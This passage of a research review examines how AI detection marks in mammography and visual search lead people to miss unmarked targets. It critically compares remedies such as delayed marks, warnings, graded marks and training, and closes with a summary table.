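Research on AI that rates a whole mammogram suggests a similar effect, although a rating is closer to a recommendation than to a cue. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI output. They showed automation bias in 36% of those cases, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. But Imaging Technology News (2023) described an earlier study in which incorrect AI advice impaired radiologists at every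 level of expertise. The experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues also recalled far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left out.

A reanalysis of the British CAD trial suggests that CAD may harm the best readers most. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) ranked the 50 readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases without CAD, and the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers, while the six most skilled recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hard ones.

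This could happen because a reader who would find only 10% of the unmarked cancers can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one who would find 60% can lose up to 60. Marks also help skilled readers less, since these readers would find most of the easy cancers anyway. In this trial CAD correctly marked 82% of the easy cancers and only 27% of the hard ones, so it helped least with the hard cancers, where the best readers had an advantage.

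The 14.5-point loss is probably an overestimate. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six readers for their good scores without CAD, and some of those scores must have been lucky. The six recalled 40% of the hard cancers without CAD, while the others recalled 29%. If the six were really no better than the rest on hard cancers, they would have dropped about 11 points on a second reading, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean affected the results much, because readers' overall skill was only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But a weak relationship makes it more likely that the 40% was luck.

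They also chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results. Among skilled readers, they found no significant effect when they analyzed only the cancers that CAD had failed to mark, so the loss on hard cancers can't simply be attributed to missing marks. The reanalysis is a reason to test skilled readers separately in future trials, but it is weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable.

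### Why a programme can find more cancers while unmarked ones suffer

Taken at face value, the reanalysis estimates imply about 32 extra correct recalls among the less skilled readers (44 × 45 × 0.016) and 13 lost among the skilled ones (6 × 15 × 0.145). The net gain of 19 is well under 1% of the trial's roughly 3,000 CAD-assisted readings of cancers, and the original researchers reported no significant effect. Because the gains and losses partly cancel, someone who read only that conclusion might assume that readers had ignored the marks.

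A gain on marked cancers can hide a loss on unmarked ones, as it did with the Ts in the simulated CAD experiment. Gommers and colleagues reported that detection rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, a gain of 5.5 points that narrowly missed statistical significance. Suppose the AI had marked 90% of the cancers. The overall gain could then come from a 6.1-point gain on marked cancers and no change on the others, or from a 9.7-point gain on marked cancers and a 32-point loss on unmarked ones, as large as the drop that Taib and colleagues found. We can't tell from the overall detection rate which of these happened.

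AI can improve radiologists' overall results even if it makes them worse at finding the cancers it leaves unmarked. Pesapane points out that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues, the same journal published another in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in detecting cancer. Taib's set was unusual because the AI had missed 14 of its 40 cancers. A system that misses one cancer in ten leaves far fewer unmarked cancers for readers to overlook.

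Large trials have the same problem. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. That is a substantial benefit, and radiologists would have to miss many more unmarked cancers to cancel it. But the total doesn't show whether they missed more unmarked cancers than they would have without AI, or how many more cancers the programme would have found if they hadn't.

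To measure the loss, researchers need to know which cancers in the comparison group the AI would have left unmarked. They can find out by running the software on those women's mammograms too and hiding the output from the readers. They also have to wait, because counting only the cancers found at screening would leave out the ones that everyone missed. Those cancers may not come to light until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, up to three years later in Britain.

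Even then, the numbers are small. If half of the Swedish women had AI-supported screening and 0.86% of that half had cancer, the rate Kunar and colleagues give for Britain, there would be about 450 cancers in the group. If the AI left 10% of these unmarked, a drop in detection from 71% to 39% would mean finding about 18 of the 45 unmarked cancers instead of 32. A trial of this size could probably detect that difference. A drop of 10 points would mean finding four or five fewer cancers, which could easily be chance.

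In early colonoscopy trials, endoscopists found more adenomas with AI marking, but *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* cites a later meta-analysis of everyday practice in which the marking made no difference. This overall result is no easier to interpret than an increase would be. The marks may do little outside trials, or they may help endoscopists find some polyps while making them miss others. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a count of the unmarked polyps, so someone would have to examine the same bowel again or review the recording without relying on the marks.

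## What reduces the cost to unmarked areas?

A better detector leaves fewer targets unmarked, but people also search less when cues are usually right. Researchers have mostly tried to solve this by changing when people see the marks, what the marks look like, or what people know about the detector's mistakes, rather than the detector itself. Some of these changes help people find a target when the mark is in the wrong place. The results are weaker when an image contains a target but no mark, which is where cueing seemed to hurt clinicians reading mammograms the most.

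### When should the marks appear?

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had students search mammograms with marks that appeared at once, only on request, or after a first unaided search. The students had no medical training, so they first learned to recognise a few cancers. In each condition they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box elsewhere in the breast, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

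Showing the boxes after a first search worked best. Students missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the image, and 21% when they gave a first answer, then saw any boxes and answered again. False alarms didn't differ reliably. The improvement was clear for cancers with a box in the wrong place, but for cancers with no box it could easily have been chance (p = .14).

Delaying the computer's box until the student has searched the image can protect that first search, because the student's eyes aren't drawn to a box and the absence of one doesn't suggest that the image is normal. The student also commits to an answer before the box appears, so any cancer they found outside it is already on record.

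By that reasoning, the delay should have helped with unboxed cancers too. Only 20 of the 695 images without a box contained a cancer, or about 3%, compared with 10% of all images, so students who saw from the start that an image had no box had some reason to search it less carefully. Delaying the boxes removed that reason during the initial search. The experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit. Students may also have searched less carefully because they knew that boxes would follow.

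Kunar describes a 2019 eye-tracking study in which Du-Crow and colleagues found signs of a "safety net" effect. People covered less of the image when they searched before the marks appeared than when they searched without CAD. Kunar takes the lower miss rate with delayed boxes as evidence against this effect, but the comparison was with boxes that appeared immediately. Delaying the boxes could reduce misses and still leave people searching less than they would without CAD. The mammogram readers tested by Alberdi and colleagues were told to look at the films before the marks, but they still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without CAD.

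As in some earlier experiments, students could get credit for a cancer they never saw by pressing the key for "present". Kunar suspects that some students found nothing at first, then saw a misplaced box and decided the software had detected something they had missed. But if students had accepted wrong boxes more readily, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal images with a box, and they didn't. So at least some of the gain is probably real. An experiment in which people click on the cancer would settle the question.

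### When a delay stops being worthwhile

The students did miss more of the correctly boxed cancers when the boxes were delayed, 11% compared with 6% when the boxes appeared immediately. They saw the same boxes either way, so they seem to have stuck to their first answer even when a box surrounded the cancer.

This loss matters more as software improves. Suppose that the overall figures of 29% and 21% give equal weight to correct, misplaced and missing boxes, as Kunar's statistical test does. Students then missed an average of 40.5% of the other cancers with immediate boxes and 26% with delayed ones. If r is the share of cancers that the software boxes correctly, the percentages missed are

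- immediate boxes: 6r + 40.5(1 − r)
- delayed boxes: 11r + 26(1 − r)

These are equal when r is about 0.74. In the experiment r was 0.60, which gives 20% for immediate boxes and 17% for delayed ones, a smaller advantage than the overall figures suggest. With software that boxes 90% of cancers, immediate boxes would come out ahead, at about 9% against 12.5%. (If the overall figures instead count every cancer once, the break-even point is about 0.85.)

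The calculation doesn't account for people relying more on software as it improves, which would keep a delay worthwhile for longer. It would also help if readers took the late boxes more seriously, and Kunar recommends training them to do so. But the result doesn't justify a rule that marks should always come second.

The delay also adds time. Students spent about 1.25 seconds on their first answer and another half second on their second. A radiologist who examines each image for longer would presumably lose more time.

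### Marks on request

Letting Kunar's students request marks, instead of showing the boxes automatically, did not make them better at finding cancers that the software had left unmarked. They asked on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer. They raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%) but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%), so having to ask mainly deprived them of correct marks.

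Some of these students were rushing. Kunar discarded about 14% of the data from this experiment as outliers, and encouraged students in the next one to take their time. Someone working through 1,000 images has a reason to decline another screen. Professionals might ask more often, or they might be just as keen to get to the next case.

Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, also found no benefit from marks that appear only on request. They divided 50 students among five conditions and had them search mock three-dimensional breast images for a T among Ls. Students who had to activate the aid did no better than students without one.

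Two earlier studies that Kunar cites had more favourable results for marks shown on request. In 2013, Hupse and colleagues found that these were more effective than automatic marks for detecting masses in mammograms. But cancers were common in their study, and readers saw some images more than once. In 2020, Drew, Guthrie and Reback found that letting people query a location reduced the harm from wrong marks, though they compared this with having no aid. Their participants earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to use the aid.

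### Warning people about the aid

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so it would be useful if it worked. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. They told half the participants that the marks were very helpful and warned the other half about them.

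A mild warning that incorrect use of the marks could make people miss a cancer had no detectable effect. The stronger warning was that the marks were often wrong, followed by the instruction "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half of the images contained a cancer, people given the stronger warning missed fewer cancers on images where the mark was in the wrong place (p = .04), and they did not miss more of the correctly marked cancers. They also raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a mark.

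When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Cancers are far rarer in real screening, so this is a serious limitation. Kunar and Watson suggest that people miss rare targets because they stop searching early and demand more evidence before reporting one, and the warning wasn't enough to overcome these tendencies.

The warning did less to prevent misses in the experiment with rare cancers, even though it was more accurate there. In that experiment, 60 of the 305 marks (20%) were on a cancer, because most marks were on normal images, compared with 60 of 105 (57%) when cancers were common. So a lack of wrong marks can't explain why people kept missing cancers despite the warning.

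There was no reliable improvement for unmarked cancers at either prevalence. That isn't surprising, because people can follow an instruction to ignore red boxes and still treat an image without a box as safe.

The comparison may also somewhat overstate the warning's benefit. The other group was told to use the marks, and part of the difference could come from that encouragement to rely on the aid. A third group with neutral instructions would separate the effects of the two messages.

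A hospital would have trouble copying the strong warning, because readers who obeyed it completely would lose the benefit of correct marks. Participants kept that benefit because they went on using the marks despite the warning. Telling readers which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss might be more useful, since it would give them something to look for, but this is a guess.

### Changing the message

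In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks on the image with a written message beside it. The 152 students in their four experiments each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the normal images. Flagged images had the message "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely". In only two of the experiments, unflagged images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

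Students generally missed more of the cancers that the aid hadn't flagged. The aid's message appeared beside the image and didn't point to any part of it, so it can't have caused these misses by drawing their eyes to the wrong place. The result fits the idea that people learn to rely on an aid and search less when it gives no alert. However, the pattern reversed in the experiment where "Cancer Likely" appeared only with flagged images, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for that.

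When every image had a message, the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger, and students missed more cancers overall. Software that displays an all-clear may therefore do more harm than software that displays nothing, and designers can leave the all-clear out without any drawback.

Patterson and Kunar also propose testing in clinics a version that shows "Cancer Present" on flagged images only, because students missed the fewest cancers with it and didn't raise more false alarms. This recommendation is harder to accept because 90 of the 110 flagged images were normal, so the message was false more than four times out of five. Definite wording also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers. Students may have missed fewer cancers overall because they made better use of correct alerts, with little or no improvement on the cancers that the aid missed. No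 group worked without the aid, so the experiments can't show how many of those cancers students would have found alone.

### Graded marks, or marks on everything

Most marking software applies a threshold, so a spot just below it gets no mark, the same as a spot rated harmless. Graded marks, such as darker ones for more suspicious spots, would show the difference.

Researchers compared graded and all-or-nothing marks in three small laboratory experiments. Untrained observers chose which of six patches of coloured dots looked most like a target and rated how likely it was to be one. They separated targets from non-targets somewhat better with graded marks, including when the aid marked only patches above a threshold. The advantage was weaker in an experiment that included rare targets. Lowering the threshold, so that the aid marked 95% of targets instead of 80% but also more non-targets, made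 no detectable difference.

These results concern overall accuracy, so they don't establish that people found more of the targets that an ordinary system would leave unmarked. The task also required little searching, because the six patches were in plain view. Sabo and Sarno used a demanding search. Students given either all-or-nothing circles or circles that included probabilities had a hit rate 39% higher on average than the other groups, and answered about 17 seconds sooner. That hit rate doesn't separate marked targets from unmarked ones either.

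A low grade might create a new problem, because a faint mark on a real cancer could reassure a reader, as low scores may have done in the study by Taib and colleagues.

Marking every possible target, as Li and colleagues did with their boxed letters, avoids singling any of them out. With the boxes, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts. In one of the two eye-tracking experiments, the boxes caused no reliable delay. In the other, people took longer to find the more visible Ts, which they rarely missed anyway, but no longer to find the faintest ones.

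Boxing every object works when software can locate the objects but can't tell which one is the target. Bags and car parks contain separate objects that can be boxed, but breast tissue doesn't. Li and colleagues suggest enhancing the image so that faint areas attract more attention, whether or not they contain a target. Neither approach shows whether people would go back to neglecting the rest if a second mark then picked out the most likely target.

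### Showing people where they have looked

People remember poorly where they have searched, so an eye tracker might help by showing them what they have skipped. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) tested this in six experiments with 109 observers, who looked for a faint shape hidden in a picture.

In three of the experiments, observers could press a key to shade the areas they had looked at or the areas they hadn't, but this made no reliable difference. In the fourth, grey rectangles covered the picture and faded as the observer looked at them, so nobody could ignore the feedback. Observers took much longer and were no more accurate.

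The last two experiments gave observers a second look, rather like Kunar's delayed boxes. After an observer had answered, the display showed only the 10 least-viewed of 24 regions, and the observer could change the answer. In one experiment, the hit rate was 80% with this feedback and 71% without it, but the feedback had no benefit when the researchers repeated the procedure with more common targets. Drew and Williams think the one success was a false positive. They cite Peltier and Becker, who found no benefit from similar feedback in three of four experiments.

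The feedback in the successful experiment may have helped so little because it rarely highlighted the region containing a missed target. The highlighted regions contained the target on only about 8% of the trials that had one, whereas observers without feedback missed 29% of targets. Even if observers had missed every target in a highlighted region, the feedback could have pointed to only about a quarter of the misses. In the rest, observers had probably looked at the right region without recognising the target.

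Neither team used automated cues. Feedback might help more when people have cues, because observers with simulated CAD were more likely to never look directly at an unmarked T.

A newer approach controls where the searcher looks. In *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) showed people parts of an image in quick succession. People searched more accurately this way than when they saw the whole image for the same total time. The method is promising to test with cues because a mark in one segment couldn't pull people's eyes away from the others. However, a mark might still make them less inclined to report anything in an unmarked segment.

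### Letting people see the aid fail

Seeing a system fail may be more persuasive than being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues later used. An automated aid raised an alarm for faults and diagnosed them. The researchers told all 24 engineering students that it could fail. For half of them, it also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers gave feedback to make sure they noticed.

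The aid then handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen misses had also been opening more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. These differences are large, but the groups were tiny. The percentages correspond to about eight out of ten students and two out of eleven.

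When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups performed almost the same, and only 22% of the students without the special training overlooked it. These students seem to have learned as much from a single real failure as the others had from the training.

People who search with cues rarely get that lesson, so training with feedback could be more valuable for them than for the students, who could see the life-support system going wrong. Airports that already insert fictional weapons into X-rays could leave some unmarked and tell screeners afterwards which ones they missed.

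The training didn't help students reject a wrong diagnosis. The aid gave one at the end, and 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. They didn't check more often when the aid was silent. If cueing works the same way, screeners who have practised only with misplaced cues may still trust the absence of a cue as much as before.

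It is unknown whether the training transfers to cueing, because the students were checking a diagnostic aid, not searching a picture. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is consistent with the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, but it is too pessimistic about the missed alarms, because training can substantially reduce one kind of error without eliminating the bias.

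### Ranking the remedies

Delaying the marks has the best evidence, because Kunar tested it directly on unmarked targets and found a large effect when marks were misplaced. Training ranks second because it is the only remedy with a clear effect when the aid gives no alert, although it may not transfer to visual search. A strong warning was tested more directly than training, but its effect was weaker and disappeared when cancers were rarer.

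Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or other untrained observers. The exception is marks shown on request, which Hupse and colleagues tested with radiologists. The table lists the remedies from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Remedy | Effect on targets without a correct mark | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks after a first search | Fewer misses with a misplaced mark, no reliable change with none | More misses of correctly marked targets, and a second look at every image |
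| Training on the aid's misses | People overlooked fewer faults, but not in visual search | Training time and more frequent checking |
| Strong warning to ignore marks | Fewer misses with a misplaced mark, but only when targets were common | Would lose the benefit of correct marks if people obeyed |
| Marks on every possible target | Fewer misses of faint targets, but not tested alongside selective marks | Slower search in some experiments |
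| No explicit all-clear | Smaller gap between flagged and unflagged cancers | None found |
| Graded marks | Not measured separately | None found |
| Marks on request | No reliable change in Kunar's experiment | People often don't ask, and lose correct marks |
| Feedback on gaze | No reliable benefit, and not tested with cues | Much slower search when compulsory |
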